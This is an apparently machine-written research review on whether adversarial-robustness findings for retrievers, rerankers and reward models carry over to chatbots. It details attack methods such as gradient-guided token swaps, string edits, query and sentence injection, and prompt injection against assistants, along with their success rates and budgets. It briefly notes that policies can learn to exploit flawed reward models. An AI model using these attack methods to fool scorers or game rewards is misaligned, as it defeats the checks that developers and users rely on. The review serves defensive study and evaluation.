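# Whether robustness findings for text scoring models transfer to open-ended text generation

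## Scoring models, generative models and what it would mean for a finding to transfer

Scoring models are language models that read a text and return a number or one of a few labels. They may rate how well a web page answers a search query, decide whether an email is spam, or grade a chatbot's reply. Generative models, such as chatbots, take a prompt and write free text. Both kinds fail when someone deliberately tampers with their input. Researchers have studied such attacks, and defences against them, for more than a decade, but for most of that time they worked on scoring models, where a wrong output is easy to check. Whether the findings also hold for generative models is still unsettled, partly because "hold" can mean several things.

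### A reranker and a language model

A search engine usually works in stages. A retriever picks a short list of candidate passages, often about a hundred, from a collection that may contain millions, and a reranker then puts the list into a better order. The reranker takes the query q and one passage d and returns a score s(q, d). *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses the example query "is caffeine an narcotic" [sic]. One candidate passage is about a medicine that contains caffeine, and another is about trees. If the medicine passage scores 3.2 and the tree passage scores −5.1, the medicine passage is ranked higher. Rerankers of this sort are "pointwise", which *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on an openly built reranker, defines as scoring every pair in isolation and sorting by the scores to produce the new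 order.

A reward model has the same form, with a prompt x in place of the query and a chatbot's response y in place of the passage. Developers train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, the "chosen" response y_c, to the other, the "rejected" response y_r. The usual training loss for such a pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the chosen response leads by 2 points, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is small; if it trails, the loss grows. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The order of the scores therefore matters, while a single score means little by itself.

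A language model that writes text works differently. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x).

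If a generative model is asked whether caffeine is a narcotic and gives "No" a probability of 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the end marker 0.9, the two-token answer "No." has probability 0.36. The other 0.64 is spread over everything else the model might write, from "Yes" to a paragraph on stimulants, and two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible twenty-token responses. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) formalise the contrast in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, where a classifier maps an input to one of C classes, a regression model maps it to a number, and a language model maps a text to a probability distribution over responses.

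### The same network with a different last layer

Scoring models and generative models often have nearly identical architectures, although their outputs differ. A language model turns the text it has read into a vector h of several thousand numbers. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by h gives one number per token, and a normalising step converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make a scoring model, developers replace the matrix with a single row w, so the score is a single number, w · h.

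*Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval* (2023) builds a reranker in this way, with a linear layer on top of the vector at the final token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same design as the most common one for reward models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the reward model started as a copy of the language model it would help train, with a random last layer. Tamber and colleagues make their reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and their reward models from Llama-3 chat models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made classifiers by replacing the last layer of models of many sizes from two families. This left the smallest, a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters because the discarded matrix had made up almost half the model, but it barely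 changed the size of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

Sometimes a text generator can produce scores even without the swap. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) explains that the reranker monoT5 is a text generator that answers "true" or "false" when asked whether a passage is relevant, and the probability of "true" serves as the score. A generator can also score a prompt x. If the target response y* is fixed, log p(y* | x) is the prompt's score. Tamber and colleagues point out that some attacks on chatbots search for a prompt that raises this score. The two kinds of model therefore differ largely in whether people use the output as numbers to compare or as sampled text to read.

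A shared body makes it plausible that scoring models and generative models have the same weaknesses, but does not establish it. Many scoring models were never generators. The retriever that Tamber and colleagues study descends from BERT, an older type of network that does not write text from left to right. It turns the query and the passage into one vector each and compares the vectors. Even when the body is the same, replacing the last layer makes a difference. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for inspecting the inside of reward models. Existing tools for generative models report their results token by token, and a reward model does not output tokens, so the library was built from scratch rather than adapted from those tools.

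### Attacks, budgets and judges

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, made to cause a failure. Schwinn and colleagues write the worst case as

δ*(x) = max d_out( f(x), f(x̃) ), over all x̃ in C(x).

Here f is the model, x the original input, C(x) the set of changed inputs the attacker may use, and d_out a measure of how far the output has moved. For a classifier, d_out can be 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute δ* exactly for a model of realistic size. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on δ*, because a stronger attack may exist. For the same reason, a failed search is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

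The set C(x) is part of the threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) organizes its taxonomy of attacks in much the same way. For text, the main points are which text the attacker may change and how much of the model they can see. Someone attacking a reranker typically controls a passage but not the query. "White-box" attacks need access to the model's parameters, while "black-box" attacks need only its outputs. A perturbation attack edits existing characters, words or tokens, and content injection adds new text, such as an unrelated advertisement.

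An attack budget limits the edits, model calls or computation that an attack may use. Tamber and colleagues let their perturbation attacks run for up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts at each step, or up to 131,072 candidates for one passage. They show that a smaller budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted cases in which the attack causes the failure. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the classifier got right before the attack, because a wrong answer on any other example might only show that the model was bad at the task. No simple program can determine whether a chatbot's free-text response is a refusal, so for chatbots they used a judge, a model (usually another language model) that decides whether a generated text counts as a failure. Judges also make mistakes, so Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak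 Judge?*, recommends that researchers check the judge against human labels and correct the success rate accordingly.

Adversarial training is a defence in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right output anyway. The attack may edit the text or apply a small continuous shift to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. Training against the second kind of attack is called embedding-space training.

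### Four claims under one name

"Transfer" has other uses in this field. A transfer attack is a text that was built to fool one model and also fools another. Tamber and colleagues use "robustness transfer" to mean that training against one attack also protects against a different one. Transfer from scoring models to generative models differs from both, and the phrase covers at least four claims.

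An attack method may transfer, but to show that it does, researchers have to run it on the other kind of model and report how often it succeeds at a stated budget. Some methods clearly have transferred. HotFlip, published in 2018 against text classifiers, uses the model's gradients (the direction in which each small change would push the output) to choose which tokens to swap. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, applied the same core idea to chatbot prompts in 2023. Methods sometimes have to be adapted, though. When Howe and colleagues applied GCG to classifiers, they changed its objective to producing the wrong label. Another attack in their study, BEAST, builds a string of tokens by sampling from the model under attack. A classifier doesn't generate tokens, so they used a small language model to supply them.

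Showing that a defence transfers takes much more evidence than showing that an attack does. An attack that breaks both kinds of model shows that both are vulnerable, but the same defence may not fix both. Researchers must apply the defence to the generative model and then attack it with methods adapted to that defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls success against attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences published at leading conferences that adaptive attacks later got past. Researchers must also measure how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a chatbot that refuses every request is trivially safe but useless. A reranker cannot refuse in this way, because it must put the passages in some order.

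Another kind of finding is a regularity, a pattern in the results such as "training against token swaps does not protect against injected text". Testing whether a regularity transfers would mean making the same comparison on both kinds of model and keeping everything else as equal as possible, which is difficult. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. On a spam-detection task, attacks succeeded more often against one Pythia model than against another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. Among Qwen2.5 chat models that received harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. Because the chat models had gone through safety training and the classifiers had not, the difference between the two groups does not establish that the regularity fails to transfer. Howe and colleagues believe the safety training accounts for the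 difference.

Finally, a hardened scoring model may improve a generative model trained with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a generative model, known as the policy, to earn high scores from a reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to some poor responses, the policy may learn to write them. A hardened reward model could therefore produce a better policy even if no attack, defence or regularity carried over. The natural test is to compare policies trained identically except for their reward model. Tamber and colleagues did so, and an LLM judge preferred the responses of the policies trained with hardened reward models. However, they used general benchmark prompts, so it remains unclear whether those policies are also more robust to adversarial prompts.

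### Why the question is open

Tamber and colleagues also argue that text scoring is a principled way to study the adversarial robustness of language models in general. They observe that attacks on retrievers, reward models and chatbots have much in common, but that researchers study them separately. Researchers can identify a scoring failure without defining harm, because an irrelevant passage should not outrank a relevant one, whatever the two are about.

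"In general" includes generative models, for which the support is thin. All the success rates the study reports come from retrievers, rerankers and reward models. An appendix adds individual successful attacks on generative models, which is some evidence that the attack methods carry over. On defences, Tamber and colleagues say that they did not directly study adversarial training for generative models, and that adapting their framework to open-ended text "requires additional design choices". An earlier method for chatbots, by Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), relied on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which requires someone to decide which responses are unsafe, a decision the scoring setup avoids. Tamber and colleagues sketch a way to combine that method with their own, in which training would stop an attack from making safe responses less likely and unsafe ones more likely, but they leave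 it for future work.

There are still good practical reasons to start with scoring models. Howe and colleagues could compare classifiers across three orders of magnitude in size. On their chatbot task, only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused over 90% of harmful requests before any attack, so the smaller models, which take less compute to experiment on, had little robustness to test. Rando and colleagues argue more generally for starting small, because researchers who cannot make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems have little hope with vaguer ones. Schwinn and colleagues agree, but their proposed examples keep the generative model and simplify only the goal, for instance to whether an attack can make the model produce a slur or reveal a hidden key. Replacing the generator with a scorer is a bigger change, and the case for simplifying the goal does not automatically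 justify it.

Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection to any such simplification, that success on the simple problem may create false confidence about the real one. Image classifiers that resisted tiny pixel changes could still fail on images with altered colours. Simple rewordings of a harmful request got past most of the leading chatbots of 2024, and people found these by hand where automated attacks had missed them. Tamber and colleagues measured attacks of a different type, namely token swaps and injected sentences.

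## What has been found about the robustness of scoring models

The first attacks on scoring models swapped words in the input to text classifiers. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, replace some of the words to change the classifier's label. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find which ones the classifier depends on most, then tries synonyms for those words. It discards any version that a second model rates as too far from the original meaning. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts blanked-out words from their context.

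Attacks of this kind still work on somewhat newer classifiers. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, ran TextFooler and a related gradient-based attack on ten models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models had to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Averaged over the two attacks, success rates ranged from 35% to 68%, depending on the model and the task. Training a model on one of the other bias tasks first usually made it easier to attack, even when it made the model more accurate. With this extra training, GPT-2's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76% to 79%, and the attack success rate from 40% to 48%.

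### Injected text

Content injection predates neural search engines, as website owners stuffed pages with search terms to fool earlier ones. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested how well modern systems resist it. Their attacker adds one passage to the collection and has no access to the model. The passage is either an unrelated text with the query or its keywords inserted, or a relevant text with an unrelated sentence inserted. They tested both kinds on five retrievers, four rerankers and two chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 (8B), which they prompted to grade a passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

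Repeating the query worked well against retrievers. One retriever, BGE-base, ranked a string of random words first in 2.3% of cases when the string began with one copy of the query, 28.2% with two copies and 43.5% with three. Against rerankers, unrelated sentences were more effective at the end of a relevant passage than at the start. With the sentences at the end, the passage still ranked in the top five in 88% to 97% of cases, but the attacker had started from the passage that the model scored highest. It ranked first, a stricter test, in 1.4% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the reranker.

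The chatbots had a different weakness. GPT-4o gave the top grade to 53% of relevant passages that began with a random sentence, though it almost never gave that grade to an unrelated passage containing the query (at most 0.2% of cases). It gave 98% of these padded passages one of the top two grades, but only the top grades are clearly errors, because the second-highest is meant for answers "hidden amongst extraneous information". Adding a second random sentence raised the share of top grades slightly, to 56%. When the added sentences were hateful, the share was 41%, compared with 63% for random sentences of similar length, whereas most of the retrievers and rerankers did not penalise hateful sentences at all.

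GPT-4o dates from 2024. Tamber and colleagues later showed that the newer GPT 5.1, with reasoning set to high, gave the top grade to a medical passage that opened with a violent instruction. This single case shows that the weakness had not disappeared, but not how common it was.

### Three models and five attacks

In a 2026 study with Oyarhoseini, Tamber and Lin tested edits and injections on the same models. They trained a retriever (BERT-base, 110 million parameters), a reranker (Qwen3-0.6B) and a reward model (Llama-3.2-3B). They tested the retriever and reranker on queries from two public search evaluations, held in 2019 and 2020, for which human assessors had graded passages from 0 to 3. The retriever ranked each attacked passage against 8.8 million others, and the reranker ranked it against the retriever's top 100. They tested the reward model on 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark,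 each with one chosen and three rejected responses. Before sampling these prompts, they removed every prompt on which any of the models already preferred a rejected response.

Three of the five are perturbation attacks on a bad text, meaning a passage graded 0 or a rejected response.

- String edits insert, delete or swap characters at random, or duplicate, delete or swap whole words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens by the HotFlip method and need access to the model's parameters.
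- Masked-model swaps replace words or tokens with suggestions from the masked language model ModernBERT-large, and the results are usually easier to read.

All three attacks use the same beam search. At each step, the attack makes 16 variants of each of the 16 texts it holds, scores all 256 variants, and keeps the best 16 candidates, which may include up to 8 texts from the previous step. The attack succeeds if the edited passage ranks first, or if the edited rejected response outscores the chosen one. Otherwise it stops after 512 steps. In one example, the passage about trees became the retriever's top result for the caffeine query after 40 gradient-guided swaps, 113 masked-model swaps or 407 string edits. All the edits were in the second half of the text.

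The other two attacks are injections and involve no search. For sentence injection, Tamber and colleagues took good texts (passages graded 3, or chosen responses) and added one unrelated sentence to each copy. They placed it at the start, middle or end in half the copies, and had a language model blend it in in the other half. An unrelated sentence should not improve a text, so the attack succeeds if the score rises at all. For query injection, which applies only to the retriever and the reranker, they inserted the query into a passage graded 0. This attack succeeds only if that passage ranks first.

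Success rates for different attacks are not comparable. A sentence injection is tried once and succeeds with only a tiny rise in the score, while a perturbation attack must change a ranking but may test more than a hundred thousand candidates. Success rates are useful for comparing models under the same attack.

Tamber and colleagues tried five kinds of adversarial training, each at low, medium and high strength. The first three use string edits, gradient-guided swaps and injected text, respectively, and penalise the model when the attacked text scores too high. The fourth is embedding-space training (PGD), and the fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores. Paraphrase training improved robustness only a little, so the combined method uses only the other four. The table shows attack success rates for models without adversarial training and models with combined training at medium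 strength, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Model | Attack | No adversarial training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | String edits | 99.7% (62.7) | 93.5% (163) |
| Retriever | Gradient-guided swaps | 100% (16.2) | 100% (24.2) |
| Retriever | Masked-model swaps | 100% (33.9) | 100% (44.0) |
| Retriever | Sentence injection | 31.2% | 10.4% |
| Retriever | Query injection | 4.31% | 1.28% |
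| Reranker | String edits | 94.2% (122) | 80.8% (273) |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided swaps | 97.9% (61.8) | 94.5% (151) |
| Reranker | Masked-model swaps | 93.8% (87.6) | 92.4% (116) |
| Reranker | Sentence injection | 21.1% | 0.32% |
| Reranker | Query injection | 3.08% | 0.03% |
| Reward model | String edits | 93.3% (97.9) | 62.7% (276) |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% (93.8) | 64.7% (272) |
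| Reward model | Masked-model swaps | 99.3% (48.6) | 97.0% (83.1) |
| Reward model | Sentence injection | 2.33% | 0.03% |

### Why the number of steps tells more than the success rate

Gradient-guided swaps beat the retriever every time, with or without combined training, but the training raised the average number of steps needed by about half, from 16.2 to 24.2. With a budget of 512 steps, most success rates are close to 100%, so they hardly distinguish a weak model from a somewhat stronger one.

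The number of steps also roughly measures how much computation the attack takes and how visible it is, because each step takes up to 256 calls to the model and usually leaves one more edit in the text. For string edits against the retriever, calls rose from about 16,000 to about 42,000, and edits from about 63 to about 163. These edits look like typing errors, so a passage with more of them is much easier to spot.

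Tamber and colleagues log a failed attack as 512 steps, so failures can inflate their averages. For string edits on the reward model, the average rose from 97.9 to 276 steps after training, but more attacks also failed, including more than a third of those on the trained model. If the averages include those failures, as the logging rule implies, successful attacks took about twice as many steps after training, roughly 136 compared with 68.

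### Six findings to test on generative models

The experiments support six general findings that researchers could also test on generative models. Most of the evidence comes from one study, by Tamber and colleagues, which was in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. No independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The three models differ in size, architecture and training data, so if the reward model behaves differently from the reranker, those differences may be the reason, rather than its being a reward model.

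#### 1. Training against one kind of attack protects poorly against another

Protection carries over least between edits and injections. Training the reranker on injected text cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.20%, but gradient-guided swaps then succeeded 100% of the time, up from 97.9%, and took fewer steps (52.4, down from 61.8). Training on string edits cut their success rate from 94.2% to 75.6%, but the rate for sentence injection rose slightly, to 23.0%. Embedding-space training, which developers also use on chatbots, left the rate for sentence injection almost unchanged at 20.1%.

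Protection carries over better between types of edit than between edits and injections. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reward model only on gradient-guided swaps, the success rate of string edits fell from 93.3% to 73.7%. The reward model is a partial exception to the weak transfer between edits and injections, since training it on injected text lowered the success rate of string edits to 85.0%.

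They summarise these patterns with rank correlations between the strength of the training and the robustness of the model. A value of 1 means that robustness always rises with training strength, however small the rise. Some of the correlations are therefore high even though the training added little protection. For the retriever, the correlation between string-edit training and robustness to gradient-guided swaps is 0.87, yet at the highest training strength those swaps still succeeded every time, in 24.3 steps on average instead of 16.2.

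Tamber and Lin had already found similar narrowness in filters, which are separate classifiers meant to catch injected passages before they reach the search system. They trained two filters the same way, except that the injected sentences were ordinary web sentences for one and hateful sentences for the other. On the 2019 queries, the filter trained on ordinary sentences missed 0.8% of the passages with an ordinary sentence injected, and the filter trained on hateful sentences missed 26.3% of them. The second filter also wrongly flagged 12.6% of clean passages from a collection of informal writing about finance, possibly because some contained coarse language.

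#### 2. Combined training protects against the widest range of attacks

Combined training is the only method that gave all three models substantial protection against both string edits and injections, but it is not always the best defence against a particular attack. At medium strength, the reranker trained only on gradient-guided swaps resisted those swaps better than the reranker with combined training (88.3% against 94.5%). Injection training alone also protected the retriever and the reranker slightly better against sentence injection.

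High-strength training on one attack can work much better than medium-strength training on the combination. High-strength training on gradient-guided swaps cut the reward model's attack success rate to 30.3% for string edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for masked-model swaps, all lower than the combined model's rates in the table. The combined model was still more robust to sentence injection, with a success rate of 0.03% against 1.04%. Tamber and colleagues do not give attack results for a high-strength combined model, so it is unclear how much more robust the combination could become.

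The masked-model swaps are the most informative test because they are the only one of the five attacks that combined training doesn't cover. With combined training, their success rate stayed at 100% against the retriever and fell only slightly against the reranker (from 93.8% to 92.4%) and the reward model (from 99.3% to 97.0%). The attacks took more steps, so some protection carried over. But much of the breadth of combined training comes from including more attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attack left out of training.

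#### 3. Robustness need not cost task performance

NDCG@10, the usual measure of search model performance, scores the order of the top ten results, here from 0 to 100. Combined training raised the retriever's average score over twelve test sets from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. The reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but it rose from 66.9% to 67.8% in a version with 8 billion parameters.

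Tamber and colleagues also report that many of their methods reduced the ordinary training loss on held-out data. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because they chose the medium strength to give the lowest held-out loss, and aimed to keep the low and high strengths below the loss of the untrained baseline. The result shows that some strengths can reduce held-out loss, but a developer who picked a strength without this tuning might do worse.

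A model's average score can also rise while its score on one task falls. High-strength embedding-space training raised the retriever's average from 57.0, its score without adversarial training, to 57.3. But its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. In one of Turbal and colleagues' tests of classifiers, making attacked examples 10% of BERT's training data lowered its initial accuracy on hate speech from 78.1% to 75.8%. So a developer can have both robustness and performance, but should check the individual tasks.

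#### 4. Larger models are not reliably more robust

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of strong reward models, trained on 26 million pairs of responses and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, without adversarial training. They attacked models of three sizes, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. String edits succeeded in 86.0%, 57.3% and 84.0% of cases, respectively. Gradient-guided swaps showed a similar pattern (86.3%, 68.3% and 88.0%). Sentence injection rarely succeeded, but its success rate rose with model size, from 0.46% to 0.56% to 2.01%.

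Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a bigger model is not always safer. The middle model started from the same Llama model as the reward model in the main experiments, and without adversarial training it resisted edits about as well as the combined-trained model did. String edits succeeded slightly less often against it (57.3% vs. 62.7%), gradient-guided swaps slightly more often (68.3% vs. 64.7%), and masked-model swaps less often (89.7% vs. 97.0%). More preference data may therefore also improve robustness to edits, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm this.

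Size has no consistent effect on robustness in other scoring models either. In Tamber and Lin's experiments, the larger of two MonoT5 rerankers was easier to fool with a single copy of the query in front of random words, ranking such text first 16.7% of the time, against 10.5% for the smaller model. But it was harder to fool when the query stood in front of an ordinary unrelated passage (4.5% against 7.6%). Turbal and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and attack success across their classifiers, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' findings for models without safety training.

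#### 5. Small attack budgets flatter a defence

Tamber and colleagues repeated one comparison with a sixteenth of the full search budget. At each step, the search kept 8 versions of the text and made 8 variants of each. It stopped after 128 steps, for at most 8,192 candidates. The comparison used string edits to attack two retrievers, one without adversarial training and one with high-strength adversarial training on string edits.

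| Search | No adversarial training | String-edit training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.7% | 78.0% |

With the smaller search, the training appears to prevent almost nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but with the larger one it prevents only about a fifth. The training slows the attack down in both cases, but someone who ran only the smaller search could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Stopping early is very tempting because thorough attacks take a lot of computing time. The full gradient-guided search against a single 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

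This check covers one model, one attack and one defence. The BGE-base result suggests that the problem is wider, because that retriever would have looked almost immune in a test with one copy of the query but did not with three. Still, a large budget is not always realistic, since someone who plants a page on the web usually cannot get a search engine to score a hundred thousand drafts first. A test with a small budget may be right for estimating everyday risk, but it is poor evidence that a weakness is gone.

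#### 6. Attacks without gradients also succeed

Much of the work on attacking chatbots and search models has focused on gradient-guided swaps, which were the quickest attack against the retriever and the reranker. Against the reward model, masked-model swaps were quicker, averaging 48.6 steps compared with 93.8 for gradient-guided swaps, and they succeeded more often. Even random string edits, which use no knowledge of language, succeeded against each of the three models in more than 93% of cases before adversarial training.

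Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore a limited defence. The attacker still needs the model's scores to guide a search for edits, so hiding the scores or limiting calls should help against edits. Neither measure stops content injection, which needs no feedback from the model.

However, the success rates for masked-model swaps probably overstate the models' weakness. The attack counts every edited passage as irrelevant and every edited response as bad, which may no longer be true after a hundred or more swaps. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, 195 swaps lifted an unsafe response above a safe refusal. The response was originally a guide to building a tool that generates racial slurs. After the swaps, its last lines warned that sharing such content was dangerous and could not be allowed. The first half of the guide was still there, so the safe refusal should still have scored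 higher, but there was some reason for the unsafe response's score to rise. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that some single swaps may fit the context well enough for a small rise in the score to mean little.

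## How failure is defined for a score and for a free text

A scoring model fails when one number is higher than another, while a generative model fails when it writes something unacceptable. In symbols, the two conditions are:

- Scoring model: s(q, d̃) > s(q, d⁺)
- Generative model: y ∈ H, with y sampled from p(· | x̃)

For the scoring model, q is a query, d⁺ a relevant passage and d̃ an irrelevant passage that the attacker has edited. For the generative model, x̃ is the attacked prompt, y the response and H the set of all unacceptable responses.

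A simple program can check the inequality. People have to decide which passages are relevant, but they do so only once, before the attack, and researchers assume that an edited passage keeps the original's label. A chatbot's response is new text, so it has no label yet. A person or a judge model has to assess each response, and judge models make errors.

The difficulty with H, the set of harmful texts, is that nobody has a precise rule for what belongs in it. H is also too large to list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^511 possible texts of 100 tokens, so even if only one in 10^400 were harmful, H would contain about 10^111 of them. Size alone would not make H hard to define, because a huge set can have a simple membership rule, such as "contains this word". An attacker can also choose from just as many 100-token passages to put in front of a reranker, but the reranker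 turns each of them into a single number.

Some failures of generative models can be defined by a clear rule. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a web page. Rando and colleagues note that the attack often has a clear goal, such as making the assistant send an email without permission, and researchers can check whether it sent one. Tamber and colleagues call the set of undesirable outputs "effectively unbounded", but they make an exception for attacks that aim at one particular output.

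### What the attacker may change

An attack on a classifier has to change the input without changing its true label. If someone replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so this isn't an interesting attack. Researchers usually keep the true label the same by limiting the size of the change. In image experiments, for example, they may let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is far too little to turn a cat into a dog.

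Harmful output, such as working instructions for a bomb, is banned whatever the prompt. Attackers therefore have no true label to preserve, and researchers almost always let them write any prompt they like. Attackers have used role play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish. Some studies even let them retrain the model or remove parts of it. Allowing this would be pointless in a study of attacks on an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate.

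Without any limit, however, the definition also counts attacks that give the attacker nothing new. Someone could paste a harmful text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and the response would belong to H. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks. The definition could require the response to contain harmful information that was not in the prompt, but then failure would depend on the input again.

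The attacks on scoring models by Tamber and colleagues fall in between, because they limit the number of search steps but don't require the edited passage to stay close to the original. Omitting that requirement usually works because an irrelevant passage stays irrelevant however badly the attacker garbles it. But heavy editing can sometimes change the score a text deserves, as with the masked-model swaps.

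Attackers also edit different texts depending on the model. Someone attacking a reward model usually keeps the prompt fixed and edits the response, which has to remain bad, while someone attacking a generative model edits the prompt, which may be nonsense.

Prompt injection is more like an attack on a search engine because the attacker controls one document but not the user's request, as with a reranker. Findings about injected text therefore have a closer parallel in AI assistants than in chatbots whose own users are the attackers.

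### Early definitions for translation and summarisation

Researchers had to define failure for generated text before chatbots were common. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked models that translate or summarise a text. They rejected the loosest criterion, that the output should change in some way, because a different "the" or "a" would be enough, and their method could easily succeed every time. Instead, they used two stricter criteria:

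- In a non-overlapping attack, the new output must differ from the original output at every word position.
- In a targeted keyword attack, the new output must contain every word on a list that the attacker has chosen.

The paper's example of why keywords matter is a German sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. Replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) gives the sentence a very different meaning.

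The table shows their results for English-to-German translation, where the input sentences had 11.5 words on average.

| Criterion | Success rate | Average number of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

A program can check both criteria, but neither measures meaning. In one successful non-overlapping attack, the German output changed from "a child in the water" to a clumsy version of "children are in the water". No word matched the original word in the same position, but the meaning was almost the same.

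The keyword criterion has the opposite problem, because the output may change in a way that the altered input justifies. One news item said that Boris Yeltsin was at home "nursing a" respiratory infection. The attack replaced those two words with "cops cops", and the summary said that he was staying home after a police arrest. The summary was wrong about the original text, but the altered text did mention police. An attack that changes 5.3 words in a typical sentence of 11.5 words replaces almost half of it. Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 attacked sentences to check that their meaning had survived, and found that the sentiment had changed in only 2.2% of them. This is weak evidence, because a sentence can keep its sentiment while its meaning changes completely.

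Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. Otherwise, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack, although the correct translation changes too. They combine the two requirements in one number,

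S = s_src + d_tgt,

where s_src is the similarity between the original and the attacked source text, from 0 to 1. The other term, d_tgt, is the relative drop in the translation's similarity to a human reference translation. If that similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, d_tgt is 0.5. An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means that the translation has lost more of its meaning than the source text has.

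Scoring attacks by S changes which ones rank highest. On one French-to-English model, replacing three words without restrictions reduced the translation's similarity to the reference by 25.6%, while scrambling letters inside three words reduced it by 23.6%. But the scrambled sentences stayed closer to their originals (similarity of 0.866, against 0.743), so S was 1.10 for scrambling and just under 1 for unrestricted replacement.

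The choice also affected defences. When Michel and colleagues trained the French model only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its score on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4. They think the score fell because the model was learning the old translations for sentences whose meaning had changed. When they trained it on sentences with scrambled letters instead, the score hardly changed (55.6).

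These numbers depend on an automatic measure of similarity that compares short sequences of characters. Its correlation with human ratings was higher than that of the two alternatives Michel and colleagues tried, but still only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. They also explain how to adapt their definition to classifiers by replacing the similarity of the outputs with a right-or-wrong score and adjusting the threshold. Translation suits this definition because, like classification, it has a correct output for each input, or at least a reference to compare with. A harmful request to a chatbot has no such reference, and the attacker has no reason to preserve the meaning of the prompt. The keyword criterion is easier to apply to chatbots, and some attacks on them are similarly designed to elicit a fixed opening phrase.

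Cheng and colleagues also concluded that sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, partly because they have an almost infinite number of possible outputs. This makes sense if the attacker wants one particular sentence, but a large output space gives the attacker more ways to succeed if any of a vast number of harmful responses will do. Their comparison is also weak evidence about text scoring models, because image classifiers take continuous inputs, which are easier to change without anyone noticing.

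### Has the problem become harder to define?

Rando and colleagues argue in the ICML 2026 version of their position paper that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones for classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They examine six research areas and list defining success as a challenge in all six and setting limits on the attacker as a challenge in five.

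Machine unlearning is an example outside chatbot attacks. Its original goal was to remove the influence of one training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one never trained on it. Researchers could define this goal precisely, and exact solutions exist. With language models, developers want to remove a whole topic, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. The topic has no clear boundary, and no single training example contains all of it.

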